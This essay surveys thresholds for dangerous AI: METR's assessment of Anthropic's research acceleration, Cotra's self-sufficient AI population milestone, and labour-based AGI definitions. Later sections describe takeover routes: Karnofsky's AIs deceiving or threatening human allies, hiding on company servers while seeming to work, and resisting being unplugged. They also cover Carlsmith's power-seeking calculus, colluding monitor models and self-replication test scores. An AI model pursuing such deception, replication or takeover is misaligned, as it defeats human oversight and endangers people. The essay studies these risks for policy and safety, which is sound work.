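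There is no agreed value of *r*. One way to estimate it from history is to divide the logarithm of the yearly growth in capability by the logarithm of the yearly growth in research. Genewein and colleagues put the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given performance) at about threefold, and they cite a newer estimate of about sixfold. If the total amount of research doubled each year, *r* would be 1.6 on the first figure and 2.6 on the second. If it quadrupled, *r* would be 0.8 or 1.3. These growth rates for research are invented. The measured rate depends on whether one counts researchers or the computing power they use, and that choice can move *r* from one side of 1 to the other. In July 2026, a METR note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a new paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain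 itself.

### Human work and computing power as bottlenecks

The model assumes that AI does all the research. When people still do some of it, Amdahl's law limits the gain. Gene Amdahl, a computer engineer, made the argument in the 1960s about programs that only partly benefit from extra processors, and the formula for one round of the research loop is a case of it. If AI does a share *p* of the work *k* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole speeds up by a factor of

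1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

If AI does 80 percent of the research work ten times faster, the overall speedup is 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Even an infinitely fast AI could not raise the speedup above 5, because the remaining 20 percent of the work would still take as long as before.

The maximum speedup rises steeply as the human share of the work shrinks, from 10 times when AI does 90 percent of the work to 100 times when it does 99 percent. A company could therefore see moderate gains for years and then a sudden jump as it automated the last few tasks. Anyone who extrapolated from the moderate gains would greatly overestimate the lead time before that jump.

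The remaining human work can also grow. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but the firms' software output rose by less. AI agents created a bottleneck in code review, where people check changes before accepting them. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often ended in a request for revisions. Suppose a project used to take 80 days of coding and 20 of review. If AI cuts the coding to 8 days but review rises to 30, the project is 2.6 times as fast, compared with the 3.6 times given by Amdahl's law if review had stayed at 20 days.

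Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and a faster AI does not create more chips. Suppose research output is proportional to the square root of labour and to the square root of computing power for experiments. If the supply of chips stays fixed, an AI that is twice as capable does research only 1.41 times as fast. The ratio of successive doubling times becomes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 1.41, so progress accelerates only if *r* exceeds 2. With an *r* of 1.5, each doubling would take 12 percent longer than the last, whereas without the bottleneck it would take 21 percent less time.

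The supply of chips is not fixed, however. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and investment in hardware by a factor of about 2.5. Better algorithms also let researchers do more with the same chips, so some experiments need less computing power as AI improves. This helps least with experiments that have to be as large as the newest models, since developers keep making those models larger. The bottleneck argument is a strong reason to doubt an explosion within weeks on existing hardware, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the pace of progress could double while companies are still rapidly buying chips.

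### The wording of Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic tried several ways of defining a threshold for this mechanism. In March 2025 it distinguished the full automation of entry-level AI research from a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. By February 2026 it was finding the lower threshold hard to rule out. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that this required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The policy it rewrote that month referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers could take this to mean either that AI improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the former.

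The current version took effect on 8 July 2026 and has two ways to meet the threshold. One is that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. This definition is based on labour, but it covers only one company's staff.

The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in its models' overall capabilities at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest it has seen sustained over at least three model generations "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", and not to more staff or computing power. Finally, continuing the trend must seem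 "likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

The last two conditions make this a causal-route definition. They exclude a company that doubled its progress by buying more chips, and a company whose AI gave it a single burst of progress with no prospect of more. Solver could help a company meet the definition, even though Solver would never close a research loop.

"Double" means two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, so effective compute, the product of the two, grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

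The policy's table of thresholds sets no lower early-warning line for automated research. Anthropic says only that it may be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" that call for milder safeguards. METR calls one of Anthropic's existing thresholds an "early warning threshold", apparently meaning the doubling of progress. The name fits well enough, since progress could double long before AI replaced Anthropic's researchers.

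Once the threshold is met, Anthropic intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems. It also plans ambitious research on security and systematic checks of its models' goals. It recommends that the industry as a whole do more, such as making a strong argument that even a developer's most privileged employees could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet those recommendations alone, and reaching the threshold does not trigger an automatic pause.

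### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside attempt to measure how much AI speeds up AI research at any company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

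METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3.

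The estimate fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration was only catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's pace.

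The choice of baseline could also make the estimate too low. The baseline in Anthropic's policy is progress made without much help from AI, but the company's staff were already using AI in 2025. If AI had already sped up progress during the baseline period, the comparison understates AI's total contribution.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 came from AI, progress without AI would have run at about 1.2 times its earlier pace, and AI alone would have multiplied that by about 1.6 rather than doubling it.

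Outsiders cannot check this attribution. METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Publishing the evidence needed to tell whether a developer has crossed the line may therefore help its competitors do the same.

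*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that an earlier estimate was about 1.7 and that newer models, some of them still internal, raised it to 1.9. Mowshowitz grants that, based on the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. METR also found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding as well.

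### How much faster the researchers would have to work

Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) also argues that a doubling of progress implies a much larger gain in what researchers can do.

Cotra argues that researchers improve algorithms but do not make training compute grow faster, so algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. In Anthropic's example, effective compute has to grow 81-fold in a year. If training compute still triples, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three years of ordinary gains in one. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of earlier progress instead of half, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra settles on a speedup of two to three times, partly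 because AI may not account for all of the acceleration.

Next, she assumes that labour and experiments contribute equally to output, which is proportional to the square root of each. A company therefore needs four to nine times the labour to get two to three times the output from the same experimental compute. Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required gain keeps rising. She estimates it at about tenfold, with wide uncertainty, and compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

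By Amdahl's law, a tenfold overall speedup would require AI to take over more than 90 percent of the work that used to fill researchers' time. Even a fourfold speedup, the low end of Cotra's range, would require more than 75 percent. It is hard to see how agents that choose hypotheses badly could take over that much, unless choosing takes up little of a researcher's time. That may well be true, compared with writing code, running experiments and fixing errors. But someone who doubts that AI has taken over so much of the work has a reason to doubt either the doubling or Cotra's assumptions about experiments.

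Lines of code are an uncertain measure of how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, calculated that the increase still implies that coding agents alone more than doubled productivity per researcher. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him. The effect on research also depends on how much of the work is coding. In a rough calculation, if research output depends on code and other work in the way that Cotra assumes for labour and experiments, eight times the code doubles output when coding counts for a third of the total and multiplies it by 2.8 when coding counts for half.

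Staff estimates are even harder to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the claim means Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all AI assistance if its technical employees could instead do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. The piece considers a gain that large very unlikely. An employee who says "four times" may be thinking only of tasks on which they use AI, or of projects they would never have attempted without it.

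Cotra's forecast depends on whether the acceleration compounds. If it does, she writes, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. In the feedback model, it compounds only if returns to research are high enough to overcome both the shortage of chips and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. One year of faster progress is weak evidence of whether it will, because an acceleration that continues looks much like one that levels off at first.

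### Two reviews and a share sale

Before its long assessment, METR published *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In that February 2026 report, Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

Much of the case rested on a survey of staff about their use of the model. METR criticised its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's original report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model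 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field.

By August, the main issue had become AI that speeds up research without fully automating it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's products, and that the company thought this had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The private version of Anthropic's report was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it gave a central estimate slightly below a twofold speedup, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

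METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it "plausible" that Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold at the time. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in these estimates, so "less than a factor of 2" gave readers a false impression of distance from the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it.

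Anthropic changed its position that autumn while preparing to sell shares to the public. Zinner compared successive versions of its prospectus, which describes the company's business and risks to investors. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it announced in the filing that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall pace and the models it expected to build, not on what its current models had shown.

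The day before, Anthropic had published a safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to act on a doubling it expects. This gives earlier warning than waiting for test results, which reflect past research, but it leaves outsiders with even less to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not publish. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

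Anthropic's old policy gave it a reason to avoid such a declaration. Under the new policy, the company faces milder duties at this point, and it has now made the declaration. One case is not enough to show that milder duties cause more candid declarations, but a regulator who wants early warnings from companies would have reason to attach modest duties to those warnings and save severe duties for a later threshold.

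### A mechanism measured by test scores

Anthropic's second condition names a mechanism, but METR's public evidence that the company met it consists largely of test scores, partly because direct tests of the mechanism become harder to run as AI becomes more useful. In the first half of 2025, METR randomly chose which tasks developers could use AI on and found that AI made experienced open-source developers about 20 percent slower. It began a larger experiment in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, judged the results unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who rely on AI most were therefore the most likely to be missing, which probably made its benefit look too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed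 who took part, and it could not measure time properly when someone ran several agents at once.

The effect of AI on a whole company is harder still to test, since there is no second Anthropic working without AI to compare it with. METR therefore compared the company's recent scores with its older ones. This comparison has the same weaknesses as score-based definitions. If Anthropic trained its newer models more closely for the benchmarks in the index, scores would rise faster without a matching speedup in research. An increase from 10 index points a year to 19 also means 1.9 times the progress only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as one lower down.

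The two kinds of definition therefore differ less in practice than on paper, but they still differ. A score-based rule would restrict or forbid a model at a particular score. Anthropic's threshold depends on how fast scores rise and why, so a very high score alone does not meet it. Explaining why scores rise requires evidence about compute, staff and how people use AI, which the scores don't provide. METR saw much of that evidence but the public did not, so the dispute outside the company was again about an index.

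There is also a dispute over whether scores reflect real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. The measure is the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes with 80 percent reliability. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and Naam found that the gap was growing. Some gap is unsurprising because internal tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and AI could still be improving rapidly from a lower level. But a widening gap suggests that benchmarks exaggerate the pace of progress as well as its level. Naam's data do not come from Anthropic, so they cannot show that METR's figure of 1.9 is wrong.

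METR has since moved towards tasks that resemble research more closely. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's employees considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

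Designing an evaluation is part of METR's own research, so this test comes much closer to the mechanism than a multiple-choice exam would. But it is slow, because skilled people have to judge every answer. A regulator who used it as the only trigger would also have had no warning, since the models failed it in the same month that METR estimated a doubling in Anthropic's progress. Anthropic's researchers could supply the judgement themselves while AI sped up much of the rest.

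## A self-sufficient AI population

An AI company with no human researchers would still depend on people to mine the quartz for its chips, run the machines that etch them and repair the power lines that feed its data centres. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra used her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, to propose a milestone at which AI needs none of these people, which she called "a completely self-sufficient AI population".

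The population consists of AI systems and the equipment that supports them: chips, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry. It is self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". Cotra uses "indefinitely" to mean until growth meets hard physical limits. She expects that growth to involve colonising space, but anyone who thinks this impossible can take the limit to be the largest AI population the Earth could support.

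### What the AIs would have to do

A self-sufficient AI population would first have to keep itself running. Buildings and power equipment wear out, so the AIs would need many robots to maintain and eventually replace this infrastructure.

The AIs could first multiply through software, for example by training smaller models to imitate the larger ones so that more copies fit on the same chips. Those savings would run out, and further growth would take more hardware. Robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines (which print circuits using light), and build new data centres and power stations.

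Some materials and energy sources would then run short, and the AIs would have to keep finding substitutes. They might also have to cope with heat and pollution from their own factories, and prepare for geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Cotra concludes that they would need to discover new science and invent technology far beyond what humans have, so the milestone includes something like a closed research loop. She thinks the hardware might end up as microscopic machines, similar to bacteria, that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

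Just to survive, the AIs must replace equipment as fast as it fails. If their factories make *m* chips a year and a chip lasts *T* years on average, the AIs can keep about *m* × *T* chips running. If chips last five years, a population that runs on ten million chips needs two million new ones a year. If its factories can make only one million, it will shrink towards five million chips, and it may collapse if that is too few to run the factories.

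In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described three stages of automation that apply to any industry. The figures below are invented and describe a chip plant that makes 100 wafers a day when people and AI work together.

| Stage | Condition | Wafers without people | Wafers without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Some output continues without people | 1 | 60 |
| Parity | Losing the AI would cut output more than losing the people | 45 | 40 |
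| Supremacy | Output rises when the people leave | 110 | 20 |

Farming has not reached even the first stage. Removing the machines would probably cut yields by well over 90 percent, but removing the people would cut them to zero, because nobody would drive the tractors. Adequacy across all of AI production comes close to self-sufficiency, but making one wafer a day may not be enough to replace the chips that wear out.

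Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year (*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, 2026).

### A substitute for "AGI"

Cotra proposed the milestone during an argument about whether AGI had already arrived. A commentator had called Claude Opus 4.5 basically AGI, and Cotra disagreed, partly because the model could not yet run a profitable vending machine. But she did not find the dispute very interesting, because people interpret phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" very differently. The disagreement is clearer with her milestone, because many people who say AGI already exists would find it absurd that AI might outlive humanity by 2036.

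She also considered a more direct milestone, the point at which AIs could take over the world if they worked together. This is closer to what she worries about, but people disagree about what counts as a takeover. Self-sufficiency is easier to define and is still clearly connected to one form of takeover, in which AIs with goals of their own kill everyone, because AIs that still needed people to run the power stations would destroy themselves by doing so.

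In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, debated this with her in the interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026). He put the chance at less than 10 percent within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. He based this partly on reporting about delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier but still have not.

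### Ability and deployment

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had already suggested a similar definition. According to Coinlive, he would call an AI AGI if, once loaded into robot bodies, it could carry on civilisation after all humans disappeared. He considered this very hard to measure, but thought it captured the difference between a tool that relies on human input and a self-sufficient form of life. He does not want AI to become self-sufficient. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik* reports that he would rather people built tools to augment human intelligence, and Coinlive reports that he thinks self-replicating AI life could mean a permanent loss of control.

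Buterin's definition assumes the AI has robot bodies, whereas Cotra's requires that the robots, mines and factories already exist and are under AI control. If an AI could run every power station on Earth but people still did the work, it might meet Buterin's definition. It would fail Cotra's, however, if it could not build enough robots before the grid collapsed.

Cotra regards this dependence on deployment as an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, because that would be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. If she is right, AI would cross Buterin's line at most about two years before hers. That lead time would be useful, but nobody can test whether AI has crossed Buterin's line by removing all the humans, whereas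 people can see robots working in mines and factories.

Even so, Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AIs do most of the research, many robots are working, people still do odd jobs throughout the industry, and nobody knows how replaceable those people are. In a later post, she explains that it would be hard to notice when AIs first cross the threshold, because no company would hand its research to AIs that could only just make progress alone. The same surely goes for chip production, since a plant owner has no reason to send all the workers home to test whether the machines can still make one wafer a day.

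### Control while people do the work

Cotra accepts that the milestone may come too late to warn of a takeover. AIs could trick or coerce people into building what they need, perhaps in secret. They might also control the world while people still did essential physical work. She therefore says developers should put safeguards in place before a self-sufficient population exists.

Holden Karnofsky described such a route in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He imagined AIs that could do roughly anything a person can do remotely from a computer, and he simply assumed they would cooperate against humanity. They would not need to be cleverer than people, because there would be so many of them. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the amount used for training could run many copies for a year. Using estimates from an earlier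 report by Cotra, Karnofsky put the number at several hundred million, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more hardware.

Karnofsky suggested that AIs might keep people from unplugging them by recruiting human allies, through deception, threats or sincere promises, to rent servers and buy property for them. The AIs might also use a company's own servers while appearing to do their normal work. From a safe base, they could then develop weapons and gather more allies. They would not need robots to do the mining, since people would go on making chips and electricity for pay.

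The number of copies is easier to estimate than self-sufficiency, because a regulator can ask a developer how much computing power it has and how much each copy uses. But a large population of AIs is dangerous in this way only if they act together against people. Karnofsky expected some warning signs of that but doubted they would be enough. He compared the situation to civil wars, in which people can quickly go from peace to fighting once they see a chance to win together.

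Joe Carlsmith's definition puts more weight on how an AI makes decisions. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered systems with three properties:

- advanced capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion;
- agentic planning, meaning that they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world;
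- strategic awareness, meaning that the model is good enough to show what they would gain from power over people.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, plans ahead but has no information about the world beyond the board, so it lacks the third property. A system that can only answer questions could have all three. Carlsmith gave a six-step argument that such systems could cause humans to permanently lose power. He put the chance of this happening by 2070 at about 5 percent. A year later, he raised it to over 10 percent.

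He deliberately set a low bar, and warned that some systems above it might pose little threat. In a footnote he wrote that he had yet to hear of a capability threshold both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubted that one exists. Cotra's milestone supports his doubt, because a takeover does not require self-sufficiency, and a self-sufficient population with no wish to harm anyone would not cause one.

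Carlsmith (2025), in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, looked more closely at when an AI would actually try. It needs the ability to plan, goals that reach far enough into the future, and a situation in which seeking power looks better than the alternatives. A simple formula expresses the last condition. Let *p* be the AI's chance of success, *S* and *F* the values it places on success and failure, *c* its dislike of what it would have to do along the way, and *N* the value of its best option that does not involve seizing power. Seeking power looks better when

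*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* − *c* > *N*.

If *S* is 100, *F* is 0, *c* is 10 and *N* is 50, the AI needs more than a 60 percent chance of success. If developers made ordinary work more satisfying to it, raising *N* to 80, it would need more than a 90 percent chance.

Self-sufficiency changes *S*. If an AI needs to keep running to reach its goal but cannot maintain a power station, a world without people is worth very little to it, whatever its chance of killing them, though a world in which people work under its control could still be worth a lot. Such an AI would therefore lose one reason to spare people when it became self-sufficient, but this milestone is little help in predicting when it might seize power.

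Cotra's argument also fails for an AI that does not need to survive to achieve its goal, one that overestimates its own abilities, or one that obeys a person who wants everyone dead. Killing everyone may well be easier than surviving afterwards, because an attack has to work only once, while mines, power stations and chip plants have to keep working for as long as the AIs run.

The formula shows what an AI would do given its goals, but not which goals it would have. The usual argument is that power helps with almost any goal. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, challenges two mathematical results used to support this argument. Carlsmith himself thinks the argument is clearest for an AI that could take over very easily in many ways, and much less so for one that might fail.

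He also describes a broader danger that he calls global vulnerability, in which people stay in power only because they manage to restrict what AIs can do or because the AIs choose not to take over. Because this is a property of the world rather than of any one model, a regulator could test every model separately and still miss it if models meant to keep one another in check colluded instead.

### Counting the people AI still needs

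Cotra responds to the problem of timing by arguing that self-sufficiency comes in degrees. She argues that if a current model tried to take over, it would try to become less dependent on people, and observers could watch for steps in that direction. In her conversation with Lee, she suggested tracking how many people AI still needs. She guessed that the number was in the tens of millions, and said that weaker milestones of this kind would probably be more useful for policy than complete self-sufficiency.

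The number of human workers AIs need matters because people can be recruited or forced. Getting ten million workers would take the cooperation of something like a country, but if AIs need only a thousand, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough. Cotra imagined a thousand unskilled workers wearing cameras and earpieces so that the AI could tell them what to do with their hands.

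Suppose the number is 30 million today and halves every year. It would fall to one million after about five years and to one thousand after about fifteen, so an early-warning threshold at one million would give about ten years' notice of the more dangerous level. If the number instead halved about every eight months, it would reach one thousand in about ten years, and the same threshold would give less than seven years' notice.

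Lee doubts that a few thousand people would be enough, because people have to climb telephone poles and be at a particular mine in Chile when a robot there cannot handle a problem. In Cotra and Lee, he expects robots to do 95 to 99 percent of many jobs while companies hire people for the rest. The number of people needed would then fall quickly at first and level off, so a forecast based on the early decline would underestimate how long it takes for AI to become self-sufficient.

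A simple count also leaves out what the people know. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. An AI that needed a thousand such experts would be much easier to stop than one that could use any thousand people. Cotra replied that companies have good reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work it out by trial and error.

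### Copies on other people's computers

Researchers have measured the software side best. RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 percent. They did better on the early stages of replication than on the later ones. AISI found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

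A model that scores well on each skill needed for replication may still be unable to replicate. If replication took four stages, and a model had an independent 60 percent chance of completing each, it would complete all four in only about 13 percent of attempts. A model that could retry a failed stage would do better, but the tests are simplified, and real companies try to detect intruders. UK AISI therefore relies on the tests more to rule out replication than to confirm it.

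Scores rose further in 2026. Live in the Future reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts in a replication test by the security lab Palisade Research, compared with about 6 percent for Anthropic's leading model a year earlier. The tests differ, so the two sets of scores can't be read as one trend. Public tracking is also incomplete. TakeOverBench's *RepliBench* page lists a top score of 68 percent, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and shows 13 months without an update.

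These results bear directly on Karnofsky's route, since an AI that can spread to other computers is harder to unplug. They are much less relevant to Cotra's milestone, because every copy still runs on chips that people made and power that people supply. A model with a perfect score could spread across the world's computers and still shut down permanently once the grid failed.

### Robots, laboratories and chip plants

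Evidence about the physical steps is more limited. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Most of these robots could do little useful work, and buyers mainly wanted them for research or marketing. Manufacturers also made about 570,000 robotic arms, which do useful work in car and electronics factories, but at the recent growth rate, annual production of these arms would take about eight years to double.

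Gearboxes are the tightest limit. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision gearboxes, and the 2025 supply would have been enough for only about 500,000 robots a year, even if no other industry had used any. Denain and Rivière think that if useful robots caused a surge in demand at the end of 2027, output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume that people run the whole effort. They estimate that factories making ten million a year would employ 40,000 to 120,000 people, who would count towards the number of people AI still needs.

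Production figures also leave out how long the robots last. The number of working robots is roughly yearly production multiplied by working life. If 500,000 were made each year and each lasted ten years, the workforce would grow to five million. If each lasted only a week and nobody repaired it, fewer than 10,000 would be working at any time. Lee considers reliability and repair a major obstacle, along with hands that lack a human's sense of touch. Cotra thinks the robots' control software is the bigger problem, in which case one good model could make many existing robots useful at once.

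In laboratories, AI has made more progress at giving instructions than at doing physical work. UK AISI found that models began to write workable plans for experiments in late 2024, and that by 2025 they were up to 90 percent better than human experts at helping people fix failed experiments. In both cases a person still handled the samples, which is closer to Cotra's workers with earpieces than to a laboratory that runs itself.

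Chip production may be the hardest part of self-sufficiency. Jack Clark's newsletter described a six-stage plan for a largely self-building industry on the Moon, in which the machines make water, simple metals and solar cells in the first stage but do not make all their own electronics until the last. Lee supposes that chip plants on Earth have already automated most routine tasks and that the remaining staff are there largely to fix machines. If so, a plant that looks almost fully automated could still stop within days of losing its staff. Cotra proposed that someone find out how automated the plants are at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips.

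### The missing measurements

Cotra said she was "craving" a detailed map of AI production that showed what people and robots do at each stage. Nobody appears to publish one, or to measure how long a power station, a mine and a chip plant could keep each other running without staff. There is also no test of whether AI could find a substitute for a material that had run out. Robot sales figures and replication scores are available, but they cover only small parts of the production chain.

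Some of the missing tests would be safe and fairly cheap. A company could keep its staff out of a data centre for a month, with people ready to step in, and record every fault the machines could not repair. A longer test would reveal more, because parts such as the roof and transformers may not need replacing within a month.

A rule would be harder to write because the milestone describes the whole of AI production, which is spread over many countries. No single developer crosses it, and no single government could stop it. A government could still require operators of chip plants and power stations to report how many people those facilities need to keep running, and to keep human staff at certain points. Keeping human staff would also preserve a way to switch the AIs off, as long as the staff could refuse to work.

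Such reports would miss one route to self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks very capable AIs might skip humanoid robots and direct people in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks this could take decades of work on a new kind of technology. If the machines arrived sooner, the number of people needed in mines and chip plants might barely change before AI stopped needing them.

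## Human labour replaced

Labour-based definitions of advanced AI measure how much of today's paid human work an AI could do, rather than how many people the AI still needs. They are the most familiar definitions, but a government that used one to identify dangerous systems would be assuming that replacing workers and causing large-scale harm go together.

### Which work counts

OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR's *AGI*, a briefing on definitions and possible effects, uses the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including difficult projects that take months. It also lists definitions based on economic results. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly adopted one that requires $100 billion in profits. The related term "transformative AI" means AI that changes society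 about as much as the industrial revolution did.

| Definition | What it counts | When an outsider could tell |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Better performance than people at most paid work, including physical work | After tests in a wide range of occupations |
| METR's working definition | Expert performance at nearly all non-physical work | After tests that last months |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's reported definition | $100 billion in profits | When the company publishes its accounts |
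| Transformative AI | Change on the scale of the industrial revolution | Possibly years after the change began |

Whether an AI meets the charter's definition can depend on whether "most" is measured by pay or by number of workers. Suppose an economy has 100 workers: 50 in physical jobs who earn $30,000 each, 40 in office jobs who earn $60,000 each, and 10 specialists who earn $200,000 each. An AI that does every office and specialist job better than the people who hold them could replace half the workers, and that half earns about 75 percent of all wages. The AI would meet the definition by pay but narrowly miss it by number of workers.

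Once AI can do a task for a few cents, the task's market value collapses, and a measure based on current prices gives it almost no weight. AI could then take over one job after another without ever accounting for half of all work by value. A threshold based on the value of work would therefore have to use wages from a fixed earlier year.

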